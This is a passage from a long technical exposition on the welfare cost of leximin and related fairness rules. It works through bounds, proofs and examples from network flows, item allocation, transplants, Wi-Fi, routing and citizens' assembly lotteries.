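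Calculating the loss takes more information than leximin does. If we replace every utility in that example with its square root, leximin still selects B, but the loss falls from 85% to 57%. The figure is therefore most meaningful when the utilities are already in a unit that people add up, such as money, hours or years of life. For example, Bertsimas and colleagues cite an estimate that delays cost American passenger airlines about $10 billion in direct operating expenses in the year to September 2008. At that rate, a schedule that added 1% to total delay for the sake of fairness would cost the airlines about $100 million a year. Researchers had proposed schedules that would cut total delay sharply, but airports and regulators did not use most of them, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off.

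### The worst case when everyone has the same maximum

Bertsimas and colleagues worked out how large the price can get when the feasible set is convex and compact and every person's highest possible utility is the same. Their limits depend only on the number of people $n$:

$$\text{max-min fairness: } 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{proportional fairness: } 1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n}$$

| People | Largest loss, max-min fairness | Largest loss, proportional fairness |
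|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 9 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

"Max-min fairness" here means leximin applied to each person's utility divided by their maximum utility. When everyone has the same maximum, this is the same as leximin on the raw utilities.

For two people the max-min limit is 11.1%. Leximin comes close to this on the two-person cake from the opening section, where it gives a sum of 1.2 out of a possible 1.33, a loss of 10%. The formula for proportional fairness gives 8.6% for two people, but it is exact only when $\sqrt{n}$ is a whole number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) gives the exact limit for every $n$, which is 6.7% for two people. The Nash welfare division of the cake loses 6.25%.

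Four departments that share a divisible budget know, before they collect any data, that leximin will keep at least 64% of the maximum possible total welfare. For a hundred departments, the guarantee falls to 4%, which is too low to be much use. Proportional fairness guarantees them 19%.

### Where the max-min limit comes from

The proof uses the fact that if the max-min value is low, the resource must be scarce in a way that also limits the efficient allocation.

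We scale utilities so that everyone's maximum is 1, and call the max-min value $\varphi$. We can assume free disposal, because both rules choose Pareto efficient options and adding wasteful ones doesn't affect their choices.

1. Leximin gives everyone at least $\varphi$, so its sum is at least $n\varphi$.
2. The point $(\varphi, \dots, \varphi)$ lies on the edge of the feasible set, since nobody can raise all the entries at once. A convex set has a supporting hyperplane at every edge point, which is a flat surface that touches the set there and leaves the whole set on one side. In numbers, there are weights $\gamma_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1, with
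$$\sum_i \gamma_i u_i \le \varphi \quad \text{for every feasible } u.$$
These are the same kind of weights that gave upper limits on the max-min value in the classroom problem.
3. Person $i$ could have 1 while everybody else has 0. Putting this option into the inequality gives $\gamma_i \le \varphi$, so no single weight is large.
4. Now take the efficient allocation, with sum $S^*$. Its shortfalls $1-u_i$ add up to $n - S^*$, and each has a weight of at most $\varphi$, so the weighted shortfalls add up to at most $\varphi(n-S^*)$. The weighted utilities add up to at most $\varphi$. Together they make up the full sum of the weights, so
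$$1 \le \varphi + \varphi(n - S^*), \quad \text{which means} \quad S^* \le n + 1 - \frac{1}{\varphi}.$$
5. Leximin therefore keeps at least this share of the best total:
$$\frac{n\varphi}{n+1-1/\varphi} = \frac{n\varphi^2}{(n+1)\varphi - 1}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share is smallest at $\varphi = 2/(n+1)$, where it equals $4n/(n+1)^2$.

Bertsimas and colleagues derive the inequality in step 4 by a longer route, through the knapsack problem. The inequality also limits the loss when the max-min value is known. With nine people, the worst value of $\varphi$ is 1/5, which allows a loss of 64%. At $\varphi = 1/2$ the loss is at most 44%, and at $\varphi = 0.8$ it is at most 18%, because nearly everybody can do well at the same time. At the other extreme, $\varphi = 1/9$, there is no loss, because $S^*$ can't exceed 1. A unit given to one person then always takes a unit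 from the others, and every way of dividing it has the same sum. The largest losses occur in between, where a group of people could all do well together if they didn't have to make room for the rest.

### Nine flows on five links

A network of five links in a row, each with a capacity of 1, reaches the 64% limit. Each link carries one short flow that uses only that link, and four long flows cross all five links.

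The efficient division gives each short flow all of its link and the long flows nothing, for a total of 5. Under leximin, five flows share each link, its own short flow and the four long ones, so every flow gets 1/5. The nine flows then total 1.8, a loss of 3.2 out of 5, or 64%.

Each unit that a long flow gets takes up a unit of capacity on all five links and so displaces five units of short traffic. The long flows together receive 0.8, and the short flows lose 4. We can separate the loss into two parts. For a row of $L$ links with $m$ long flows, it is

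$$\frac{m}{m+1} \times \frac{L-1}{L}.$$

Leximin gives the long flows a fraction $m/(m+1)$ of the capacity, and moving capacity from short flows to a long one loses a fraction $(L-1)/L$ of its value. Both fractions are 4/5 here. With a single long flow, they are 1/2 and 4/5, and the loss is their product, 40%. If the "long" flows used only one link each, the loss would be zero, however much capacity they took.

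Proportional fairness gives each short flow 5/9 and each long flow 1/9, because it raises a long flow only if that flow's percentage gain exceeds the five short flows' percentage losses combined. The sum is about 3.2 instead of 5, a loss of 36%. With nine people, proportional fairness loses the most on a different network, which has three links, three short flows and six long flows. Each short flow gets 1/3 and each long flow 1/9, so the sum is 5/3 instead of 3, a loss of 44%.

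### When some people could gain far more than others

With unequal maxima, the limit for scaled leximin becomes

$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \times \frac{\text{average of the maxima}}{\text{largest of the maxima}}.$$

Suppose the five short flows in the network carry traffic worth 10 per unit and the long flows carry traffic worth 1. Scaled leximin still gives every flow a rate of 1/5. Total welfare is 10.8 out of a possible 50, so the loss rises from 64% to 78%, the maximum given by the formula.

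Raw leximin loses much more welfare, and the formula doesn't apply to it. To equalise utilities, it has to give the long flows ten times the rate of the short ones. Every flow then has a utility of about 0.24, so the sum is 2.2 and the loss is 96%. The choice between raw and scaled utilities can therefore affect total welfare more than the choice between leximin and another rule.

When one of two people gets ten times as much from any share, raw leximin loses 82% of the maximum total and scaled leximin loses 45%. As that factor grows without limit, the raw loss approaches 100%, but the scaled loss never reaches 50%. With $n$ people and a convex set, scaled leximin can't lose more than $1 - 1/n$ of the maximum total. Drawing lots for everything would give each person $1/n$ of their maximum on average, so scaled leximin gives everybody at least that fraction. Its total is therefore at least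 $1/n$ of the sum of everyone's maxima, which no allocation can exceed.

The formula above is looser when one person's maximum is much larger than the others'. For ten people, it then allows a loss of nearly 97%, although the true limit is 90%. Cao and colleagues showed that the worst possible case is one large maximum and many tiny ones. They also derived limits that are exact for any list of maxima and found that the limit rises as the maxima become more unequal. A planner who knows only each person's maximum can therefore tell whether the loss might be severe.

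The opening example also has unequal maximum utilities (4, 60 and 60) and a fixed list of options. Lotteries alone don't help, because any chance of C lowers the first person's expected utility below 4, so leximin still picks B. If we allow lotteries and also scale the utilities, leximin picks B about 22% of the time and C otherwise. The expected utilities are then about $(3.2, 48.3, 48.9)$, and the loss of total welfare drops from 85% to 18%, but the first person gets 3.2 instead of 4.

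### Fixed options and whole items

If the set of possible utilities isn't convex, leximin can lose almost all of the total welfare, even with two people whose maximum utilities are equal. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which a planner can give the whole resource to either person, for utilities of $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, or split it, for $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$. Leximin splits it, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the loss is 98%. They suggest that this can happen when two mobile phones transmit at once and interfere with each other. If the phones can take turns, the set becomes convex, each person gets 1/2, and there is no loss.

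Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, studied items that people can neither split nor share by lottery. They assume that each person's values are additive and sum to 1, and they define the price as the highest possible total welfare divided by the total under the fair allocation. A price of 3/2 means losing one third of the highest total.

That is the worst that leximin can do with two people. Suppose one person values three items at 50, 49 and 1, and the other values them at 50, 1 and 49. If each takes the item they value at 49 and one of them also takes the item both value at 50, the utilities are 99 and 49. Leximin instead gives one person the disputed item and the other person the remaining two, so each gets 50. The worse-off person gains 1, the better-off person loses 49, and the sum falls from 148 to 100. Tossing a coin for the disputed item,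 with each person keeping the item they value at 49, would give each an expected 74 and keep the sum at 148. Maximizing Nash welfare gives 99 and 49 without a coin toss, since $99 \times 49$ is far more than $50 \times 50$. Its worst-case loss for two people is between 15% and 20%.

The losses grow quickly with more people. In an example with ten people and ten items, person 1 values only item 1, at 1. Each other person values the item with their own number at 0.01 and the item just before it at 0.99. The efficient allocation gives each item to the person who values it most. Person 1 gets item 1, persons 3 to 10 each get their 0.99 item, and person 10 also gets item 10. The total is 8.93, but person 2 gets nothing. Leximin also gives item 1 to person 1, but person 2 must get something, so person 2 gets item 2. Person 3 must then get item 3, and so on through person 10. Persons 2 to 10 end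 up with 0.01 each, so the total is 1.09, a loss of 88%.

A coin toss also recovers much of the lost welfare here. The planner can toss a coin between the leximin allocation and one that gives persons 2 to 10 the items they want and person 1 nothing, which gives everyone an expected utility of 0.5. A leximin lottery gives everyone at least that much, so the expected utilities sum to at least 5 and the loss is at most about 44%.

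The loss can't be much worse than in this example, because a leximin allocation always has a sum of at least 1. Bei and colleagues prove this by passing bundles around a circle. Suppose the sum were below 1. Each person's values for all the bundles add up to 1, so each person must value some bundle more than its owner does. If we draw an arrow from each person to the owner of such a bundle, some of the arrows must form a circle. When everyone on the circle takes the bundle their arrow points to, each of those bundles goes to someone who values it more. The sorted list of utilities improves, so the allocation wasn't leximin. Since the best possible sum is at most $n$, leximin keeps at least $1/n$ of it, and the ten-person example shows that for large groups it may keep little more than that.

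The plain maximin rule has no such guarantee with three or more people. If two people want only item 1 and a third wants only item 2, the smallest utility is zero under every allocation. Maximin therefore permits all of them, including one in which nobody gets anything they want. Leximin would satisfy two of the three people.

Maximum Nash welfare also keeps only a share of order $1/n$ in the worst case, because it too avoids giving anyone zero utility, however much total welfare is lost. Someone who only needs EF1 can do better. Bei and colleagues report that Barman and colleagues later found an algorithm whose EF1 allocations always keep a share of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is the best order any method that guarantees EF1 can achieve.

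### The classrooms, in theory and on realistic data

The classroom lottery has a worst case of the same form as the network. Suppose a building has 10 free rooms, 10 schools need one room each, and 100 schools need all 10. The district could serve 10 schools by giving the rooms to the small ones. Leximin instead chooses with equal probability among 101 allocations, one for each large school and one for the small schools together, so every school has a 1/101 chance of being served. The expected number of schools served is 110/101, or about 1.1, which is a loss of 89%.

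This comes from an example by Kurokawa and colleagues with $k$ rooms, $k$ small schools and $k^2$ large ones. They show that no proportional rule can serve more than 2 schools on average there, although $k$ schools would fit. Leximin therefore isn't especially wasteful, since any rule that gives each large school its $1/n$ chance loses about as much welfare. The efficient alternative never gives the $k^2$ large schools a room.

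Leximin preserves the number of rooms in use better than the number of schools served. Kurokawa and colleagues proved that leximin fills, on average, at least a quarter of the rooms that any allocation could fill. They conjecture that the true figure is a half, because leximin never fell below it in millions of random examples.

When a single building can't hold every school, leximin provably fills at least half its rooms on average. Suppose some draw fills only $t$ of the building's $c$ rooms, with $t$ less than $c/2$. Every school left out must need more than the $c-t$ empty rooms, or it would have been included. Leximin gives each of those schools at least as high a chance of a place as it gives this draw, so this draw comes up at most half the time. Every other draw includes at least one of those schools and so fills more than $c-t$ rooms. The average is therefore at least $\tfrac12 t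 + \tfrac12(c-t) = \tfrac12 c$.

A single draw can do much worse than the average. In another of their examples, with $k=10$, the first building has 10 rooms, which ten small schools could share but two large schools each need in full. The second has 100 rooms, which one school needs in full and another needs only one of. The leximin lottery fills 55% of the rooms on average. A large school gets the first building with probability 2/3 and the one-room school gets the second with probability 1/2, so both happen together with probability at least 1/6. In that case, the district serves 2 schools when it could serve 11, and uses 11 of its 110 rooms.

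Nothing like this happened in the realistic simulations that Kurokawa and colleagues based on the district's records. They gave each building a random quality score, so that many schools accepted the same popular buildings, as in the district. They ran 500 simulations for each number of schools from 5 to 300. On average, leximin served at least 98% of the schools that could have been served and filled at least 98% of the rooms that could have been filled.

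This is probably because the simulations had at least five buildings for every school. A school that lost one building could usually go to another, and few draws involved a choice between one large school and many small ones. The worst case has a single building and eleven times as many schools as rooms. A district with a few crowded buildings would fall in between, and the 98% figure is weak evidence for that case.

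### Matching workers to jobs

In the job-matching problems of Castera and colleagues, leximin always reaches the largest possible number of matches, so it loses no total welfare. Each worker fills one job whichever group they come from, so moving a job from one group to another displaces at most one worker.

A stricter idea of fairness can greatly reduce total welfare even there. Castera and colleagues also consider opportunity fairness, which requires every group to get the same fraction of the jobs it could fill alone. Suppose one group can fill 100 jobs that no one else can do, and ten other groups compete for the same 10 jobs. Each of the ten can get only a tenth of what it could fill alone, so the rule also limits the first group to a tenth of its 100 jobs. The total is 20 matches, whereas leximin reaches 110 by giving the ten groups one job each and letting the first group fill all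 100.

With $K$ groups, exact equality can shrink the number of matches by a factor of up to $K-1$. For two groups the factor is 1, so equality loses no matches. The 90 unfilled jobs in the example help nobody, which is why a leximin rule that lets better-placed groups improve once the others can't is preferable.

### Random tastes

The price also tends to vanish when people's tastes are independent. Glazner and Leshem prove that if each person's value for each item is a separate random draw from one distribution, the price of max-min fairness tends to zero as the number of items grows, whether the number of people stays fixed or grows in proportion.

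With a fixed number of people and many items, giving each item to whoever values it most is already nearly fair. If two people's values for 1,000 items are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher value for each item averages 2/3. Each person gets about half the items, for a total value of about 333. The same approach is nearly fair for any distribution of values with finite variance.

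When each person gets one item, the argument uses perfect matchings. In a random market of $N$ people and $N$ items, everybody can have an item they accept once each person accepts, on average, a little over $\ln N$ items. For 100 people, $\ln N$ is about 4.6, so the worst-off person gets an item roughly as good as their fifth favourite out of 100. The efficient allocation does slightly better on average by giving each item to the person who values it most.

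Whether that difference matters depends on how much more a person values their favourite than their fifth favourite. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the max-min value for 100 people is about 0.95 and the efficient average is 0.99, so the loss is at most about 4%. When values follow an exponential distribution, with a few high values and many low ones, the corresponding figures are 3.1 and 5.2, so the loss is at most 41%. For a million people, the limit is still 22%. Actual losses should be smaller, since most people get more than the smallest utility. However, Glazner and Leshem note that the convergence can be remarkably slow.

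Their theorem for markets where the numbers of people and items grow together doesn't cover distributions with heavier tails, such as the lognormal or the Pareto, under which a few matches are worth far more than the rest. Under a Pareto distribution, the gap in value between a person's first and fifth choices widens as the market grows, and the proof no longer bounds the loss.

The assumption that everyone draws their values from the same distribution matters more in practice. In this model, nobody values every item far less than others do, and no item is a favourite with everyone. If one person values everything at a hundredth of what others do, raw leximin has to give that person a large share of the items, and the averaging that makes the welfare loss vanish no longer applies.

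### Transplants

Organ transplants have both features that the random model leaves out. Cao and colleagues report that 43,617 new patients joined the American kidney waiting list in 2021, while surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Planners usually measure the benefit in years of life, adjusted for health. Patients differ widely in how many years they stand to gain, and scaling those differences away would treat one year for a frail patient as equal to several for a healthier one. The limits for equal maxima therefore don't apply, and a rule that favours the patients with least to gain can give up many years of life.

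The loss is smaller in kidney exchange, where patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. According to Cao and colleagues, Dickerson and colleagues showed in 2014 that the price of fairness is small in the standard model, and then tested two definitions of fairness on real and simulated data. When the aim is to maximise the number of transplants, giving a kidney to one patient instead of another usually leaves the number unchanged. Transplants are lost when a hard-to-match patient takes a place in a swap that would otherwise have led to two or more transplants. The one-link and five-link flows differ in the same way.

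Cao and colleagues cite a 2022 study of the American heart transplant system by Hasankhani and Khademi, which found that proportional fairness loses less total welfare than max-min fairness. Theory predicts the same ordering in the worst case.

### Measuring the loss on actual data

The general limits are most useful before any data exist. Once the utilities are available, a planner can compute the welfare loss directly by running the leximin procedure and then solving one more program that maximises total welfare. For divisible goods, this extra program is linear. For items with additive values, the maximum is easier to find, since it comes from giving each item to whoever values it most.

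We can also see where the loss arises by fixing a minimum utility $t$ for everyone, maximising the sum subject to it, and repeating for higher values of $t$ up to the max-min value. In the nine-flow network, guaranteeing every flow a rate of $t$ leaves a sum of $5 - 16t$, so each 0.01 increase in the minimum lowers the total by 0.16, all the way up to $t = 1/5$. On other convex sets, the loss from each equal step stays the same or grows as the minimum rises, so the last step loses at least as much as any earlier one.

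With fixed options or whole items, the sum can drop suddenly as the required minimum rises. In the three-item example, it stays at 148 for every minimum up to 49 and falls to 100 at 50. In the opening example, it is 123 for a minimum of 3 and 19 for a minimum of 4. A planner who sees such a drop should check how reliable the nearby utilities are, because a one-point error in the first person's utility could account for the whole loss. A steep drop at the last step can also mean that most of the resource is going to one person who gains very little from each unit.

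## Recognising when the worst-off person decides everything

Suppose ten people divide one unit of a resource. Nine of them get a utility of 1 from a whole unit, and the tenth gets only 0.01. Leximin raises everyone to the same utility $u$, which takes a share of $u$ for each of the nine and $100u$ for the tenth:

$$9u + 100u = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = \tfrac{1}{109}.$$

The tenth person receives 100/109 of the unit, about 92%, and everyone ends up at about 0.009. The total under leximin is about 0.092, whereas the other nine could have shared a total of 1 if the tenth received nothing.

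If the tenth person's rate is $r$ instead of 0.01, and there are $n$ people in all, that person's share is

$$\frac{1/r}{(n-1) + 1/r}.$$

The loss depends on how $1/r$ compares with the number of other people. With 1,000 others instead of nine, the same person takes only 9% of the unit, and the total falls from 1 to 0.91. One badly placed person therefore lowers the total much more in a small group than in a large one, but the loss does not shrink as the group grows if such people make up a fixed fraction of it.

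A low rate isn't enough to produce this result. Suppose the tenth person can't use more than 0.05 of the unit. Their utility stops at 0.0005, and leximin divides the remaining 0.95 among the other nine, who get about 0.106 each. One person can keep everyone else's utility low only if more resources keep helping that person a little and those resources have to come from the others.

Starting levels matter too. If the nine already have a utility of 0.02 each and the tenth has none, even the whole unit raises the tenth only to 0.01, so leximin gives the tenth person all of it.

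### Patients who can absorb a whole budget

Writers on health care call this last case the bottomless pit. Arrow's example of treatment that impoverishes a society has the same structure, and the same problem can arise on a smaller scale in a hospital budget.

Suppose a hospital has 10 million to spend and measures health on a scale from 0 to 1. One patient is at 0.10, and each million spent on them adds 0.001. Another 1,000 patients are at 0.5, and a treatment costing 10,000 per patient would raise them to 0.8. The budget would cover all 1,000. Under leximin, the hospital instead spends it all on the one patient, who rises to 0.11. If the effects last a year, this gains about four days of full health, while treating the 1,000 would have gained 300 years.

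Now suppose the expensive treatment did not exist. Nothing could help the worst-off patient, so leximin would move on to the next worst-off and treat all 1,000. Adding the barely effective treatment as an option leaves those 1,000 people untreated.

Who counts as worst-off depends on the period that the utilities cover. If they measure health over a whole life, a very ill 90-year-old may be one of the best-off patients, and a moderately ill 30-year-old one of the worst-off. Switching from current to lifetime health can change who is at the bottom, but one patient can still decide the whole allocation, because a very ill child with an expensive and barely effective treatment would be at the bottom on either measure.

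### One slow device on a wireless network

The worst-off user can determine everyone's speed even when nobody has chosen max-min fairness. Wi-Fi devices using the 802.11b standard send at up to 11 megabits per second (Mb/s), but a device with a weak signal may drop to 1 Mb/s. In *Performance anomaly of 802.11b*, Heusse, Rousseau and colleagues (2003) traced the effect on the other devices to the method that decides who transmits next, which in the long run gives every device the same chance of access, however long it then occupies the channel. They derived formulas for the resulting speeds and checked them against simulations and measurements.

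If we ignore overheads, a fast device needs 1/11 of a second to send a megabit and a slow one needs a full second. When the two send packets of the same size, each sends one megabit every 12/11 seconds, so both run at about 0.92 Mb/s and the slow device occupies the channel 92% of the time.

| Division | Fast device | Slow device | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of packets | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.83 |
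| Equal airtime | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Everything to the fast device | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Equal airtime is the usual remedy, and *Fair Time Sharing Protocol* proposes it for 802.11b hot spots. The appeal of equal airtime is that each device gets exactly the throughput it would have if both devices ran at its own speed. But it isn't a remedy for the slow device's user, who loses nearly half of their 0.92 Mb/s.

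Equal airtime is also a max-min rule, with time instead of data as the utility. *Max-min Fairness in 802.11 Mesh Networks* (Leith, Cao and Subramanian, 2010) derives max-min fair data rates for networks of linked Wi-Fi cells, then extends the method to airtime when devices have different speeds. The extension is easy because the fraction of time a device spends sending successfully is its data rate divided by a constant.

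Slow users limit others less in wired networks. In the two-sender network from the opening section, the second sender's slow line works like the cap in the ten-person example, so the first sender can still have more. In *Rate Performance Objectives of Multihop Wireless Networks* (2004), Radunović and Le Boudec proved that wireless networks in which devices relay messages have no such caps. If batteries last long enough, the max-min fair allocation in these networks gives every flow of data the same rate, whatever the layout, the routes or the limits on transmission power.

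The proof turns on what they call solidarity. Suppose flow A has a higher rate than flow B.

1. Take a period when one of A's links is transmitting, and split off a very short part of it.
2. In that short part, silence A's link and let one of B's links transmit instead, with its power set so that it disturbs other users no more than A's link did.
3. Do the same for every link that B's data has to cross.

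Flow A has lost a little, flow B has gained a little, and no other flow has lost anything. Since A started with more than B, the original allocation wasn't max-min fair. The same argument works for any two flows with different rates, so every flow must get the same rate as the worst one.

*Why Max-min Fairness Is Not Suitable For Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* gives a calculated example in which eight devices stand in a ring, each sending to its neighbour, and a ninth in the centre sends to a receiver some distance from the ring. As that receiver moves further away, max-min fairness pushes all nine rates towards zero. Maximising the total rate instead shuts down the central device when the receiver is far away. Proportional fairness keeps the ring's rates at the same order of magnitude at every distance, although the central device's rate still tends to zero.

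The theorem assumes an ideal scheduler, long battery lives and devices that can all hear one another. In numerical tests with limited batteries, the inefficiency persisted except when battery lives were so short that max-min fairness, proportional fairness and maximising the total rate gave nearly the same rates. Radunović and Le Boudec recommend proportional fairness as the standard for judging such networks and as the basis for a redesign of 802.11. They consider equal airtime hard to extend to devices that adjust their power or speed.

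### Outliers in road networks and machine learning

An outlier can also distort a fairness limit added to a different objective. Traffic planners who want to minimise total travel time may have to send some drivers on slower routes, so they limit how unequal the journeys can be. A common measure divides the longest journey time by the shortest among drivers with the same start and destination. If 99 drivers take 10 minutes and one takes 30, the ratio is 3, the same as if half the drivers took 30.

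Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, propose dividing the average journey time by the shortest one instead, which gives 1.02 for the 100 drivers. They prove that this ratio is always below the usual one unless all journeys take the same time, and that capping it allows a total travel time at least as low as capping the usual ratio at the same value.

An example with two roads shows how limiting the longest journey differs from limiting the average. A wide road always takes 60 minutes. A narrow one takes 60 minutes if everybody uses it, 30 if half do, and so on in proportion. Splitting the drivers evenly gives the lowest average, 45 minutes, which is 1.5 times the shortest journey. The longest journey is twice the shortest. If planners limit the average to 1.5 times the shortest journey, they can keep the even split. To keep the longest journey within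 the same limit, they have to move drivers to the narrow road until two-thirds of them use it. The journeys then take 40 and 60 minutes, and the average rises to 46.7.

This saving is expected, because the same number is a looser limit when it applies to the average. The new measure is less sensitive to one unusually long journey, but it is still sensitive to one unusually short one. If one driver takes 1 minute and 99 take 10, the average is 9.9 times the shortest journey, so a single driver can make the whole system look unfair.

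In machine learning, some training methods minimise the error of whichever group of people the model serves worst by repeatedly raising the weight of the group with the highest error. Suppose a fifth of one group's labels are wrong at random, so no model can predict them with an error below 20%, while the other groups could reach 5%. The noisy group has the highest error however long training continues, so it keeps all the weight. The other groups' errors can then rise from 5% to almost 20% without affecting the objective or helping the noisy group. Leximin would avoid this waste, but it would still put a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point for the worst-off group ahead of any gain for the others.

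### When raising the smallest chance makes someone certain

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen residents who study a public question and recommend a policy. Organisers invite a large random sample of people, ask the volunteers about things like age, education and opinions, and draw the panel by lottery. The panel must meet quotas, such as equal numbers of men and women. Each volunteer's utility is their chance of selection. These chances always add up to the number of seats, so the price of fairness is zero, but leximin can still produce extreme results.

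Assembly organisers widely use algorithms that make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, and leximin is one of them. Leximin's priorities make it vulnerable to volunteers who lie about themselves. In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied what volunteers can gain by lying.

Some gain from lying is unavoidable. In one example, based on a real case, a ten-person panel on climate policy reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change and eight for people who are more concerned. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. An honest volunteer among the other 96 has a chance of 8/96, or about 8%, of being selected. If that person claims to be less concerned, they join a group of five competing for two seats, and their chance rises to 40%. Any method that fills the quotas and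 treats everyone in a group alike gives these same chances.

A liar can do much better under leximin. The proof uses a pool like this one, whose numbers and labels are invented. A panel of ten must have five city and five country residents, and five people with degrees and five without. The volunteers are 81 city residents with degrees, 10 country residents with degrees, 10 city residents without degrees, and no country residents without degrees.

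Graduates must fill the five country seats, which uses up all the graduate seats, so no city graduate can serve. If one of them falsely claims to live in the country and have no degree, a panel can include this person, one other city graduate, four country graduates and four city non-graduates. If the liar's chance is $p$, each of the remaining 80 city graduates has a chance of $p/80$. These are the smallest chances in the pool, and the only way to raise them is to raise $p$, so leximin sets $p=1$. The liar is then certain of a seat, and each of the 80 has a 1.25% chance.

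Nash welfare does the same here, because 80 small factors in the product all grow with $p$. Leximin protected against such lies in the classroom lottery because a school that understated its needs got rooms it couldn't use, but a panel seat is worth just as much to someone who lied to get it.

Researchers have since proposed three other objectives:

- Flanigan and colleagues prefer to minimise the largest departure from equal chances, which in this pool amounts to minimising the highest chance.
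- Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose "Goldilocks", which penalises chances that are too high and chances that are too low. It minimises the highest chance divided by the average, plus the average divided by the lowest.
- de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, choose uniformly among all the panels that meet the quotas, which they call maximum entropy.

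Each of them gives the liar in the invented pool these chances of a seat. The larger pools have ten and a hundred times as many volunteers of every kind, but still only one liar.

| Objective | About 100 volunteers | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum entropy | 98% | 68% | 17% |
| Goldilocks | 89% | 28% | 9% |
| Minimise the highest chance | 45% | 5% | 0.5% |

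Recruiting more volunteers helps limit manipulation under every objective except leximin. De Azevedo and Gölz proved that, as the pool grows, maximum entropy resists manipulation about as well as any method can, but in this example the effect shows only in a very large pool. Ten real pools they list had between 70 and 1,727 volunteers.

Flanigan and colleagues tested the objectives on eight real pools, copying the volunteers to imitate larger ones. In one test strategy, which needs no knowledge of the algorithm, a volunteer lies by giving the answer to each question that is rarest among volunteers relative to the population. Leximin and Nash welfare remained easy to exploit this way even in the large pools, while the gain from lying under Flanigan and colleagues' preferred objective fell quickly as the pools grew. However, that objective limits only the highest selection probabilities, and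 in each of the eight pools it gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection.

Baharav and Flanigan compared the objectives on nine real pools. In the pool where leximin did worst, its highest chance of selection was 3.5 times as high as it needed to be. Goldilocks reduced this to 1.38 times, but its smallest chance was only 70% of leximin's. In seven of the nine pools, Goldilocks's smallest and highest chances were both within 10% of the best possible. In four of those seven, however, the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat, so the highest chance was 100% under every method.

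The largest comparison, by de Azevedo and Gölz, covers 47 real lotteries.

| Objective | Smallest chance, on average | Highest chance, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.4% | 90.9% |

In the median lottery, somebody was certain to get a seat under all three objectives. The quotas and the shortage of some kinds of volunteers seem to matter at least as much as the objective. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who lie usually do so on their own and about things that are hard to check, so a quota on an opinion is riskier than one on age. Flanigan and colleagues suggest dropping quotas for the features on which volunteers differ most from the population, or recruiting more people.

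### Finding out whether one person fixes the result

In the ten-person example everyone ends up with the same utility, so we can't tell from the sorted utilities whose presence lowers the others' utility most. We can find out by leaving each person out in turn and recomputing the allocation. Leaving out the tenth person raises everyone else from 1/109 to 1/9, about twelve times as much, whereas leaving out one of the nine raises everyone else only to 1/108. Removing anyone frees some of the resource, so we need to compare the gains across people.

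This test can miss a pair of outliers. If two of the ten people have a rate of 0.01, everyone gets 1/208. Removing one of them only raises this to 1/108, but removing both raises it to 1/8. The test should therefore remove the people with the largest shares together as well as separately. This shows how much the result depends on them, and doesn't imply that they should get nothing.

The dual values of the max-min program give similar information from a single run. These are the weights $\lambda_i$, summing to 1, that we used to identify the stuck people in the section on divisible shares. In the ten-person example they are proportional to the shares, so the tenth person has weight 100/109 and the others have 1/109 each. If we allow the tenth person to fall 0.001 below everyone else, the level the others can reach rises by $0.001 \times 100/109$, or about 0.0009. The same allowance for one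 of the nine raises the level by about 0.00001.

In the previous section's worst-case proof, everyone's maximum utility was 1, so no weight could exceed the max-min value. With other maxima, each person's weight times their maximum cannot exceed the max-min value. If a person's weight is close to 1, the max-min value is therefore close to the most that person could get with all the resources. For the tenth person, the max-min value divided by the weight is exactly 0.01.

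Losses can be high even when no individual has a high weight. In the network of nine flows that lost 64% of its total, no flow has a weight above 1/5. The four long flows have a combined weight of 4/5, so the conflict is between two kinds of traffic, and removing any single flow would change little.

A high weight on one person doesn't always mean that person is holding others down. In the two-sender network, the second sender has a weight of 1, but the first sender still rises to 5 in the next round. We also need to check whether people who could do much better stop at the same level as the person with the high weight. Some programs have several sets of valid weights, so a solver may put all the weight on one person when several are stuck. Leaving that person out and solving again shows whether they alone were limiting the level.

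Next, the planner should check the rate that produces the low utility. If the tenth person's rate is really 0.02, everyone's utility nearly doubles, to 1/59, but it hardly changes if one of the other nine has a rate of 2 instead of 1. A planner with limited time to check data should therefore spend it on the people with the highest weights.

Rates close to zero need particular care because leximin's allocation changes abruptly at zero. If the tenth person's rate is 0.0001, leximin gives them 99.9% of the unit and leaves everyone with about 0.0001. If it is exactly zero, nothing can help them, and the others get 1/9 each. If the rate can't be measured precisely enough to distinguish 0.0001 from zero, we can't determine which allocation leximin requires.

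The lowest figure in a large group is also more likely than most to be a mistake. Suppose that 1,000 people have a true utility of 50, and that we measure each with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest measurement will be about 34 on average, and leximin would give that person priority only because of the error. Measuring the lowest few people again takes little effort, and their second results will tend to be much closer to 50. But asking again won't expose a deliberate lie, so where people report their own utilities, the check has to use other evidence.

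Finally, we can repeat the calculation with each person's utility divided by that person's maximum. In the ten-person example, everyone gets a tenth of the unit. On the original scale, the nine have utilities of 0.1, the tenth has 0.001, and the total is 0.901, almost ten times as much as before. If the two versions give similar divisions, the differences in scale between people have little influence. If they differ this much, the planner has to decide whether the rate of 0.01 is a real disadvantage or only reflects how utility was measured.

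## Keeping absolute priority or choosing a milder rule

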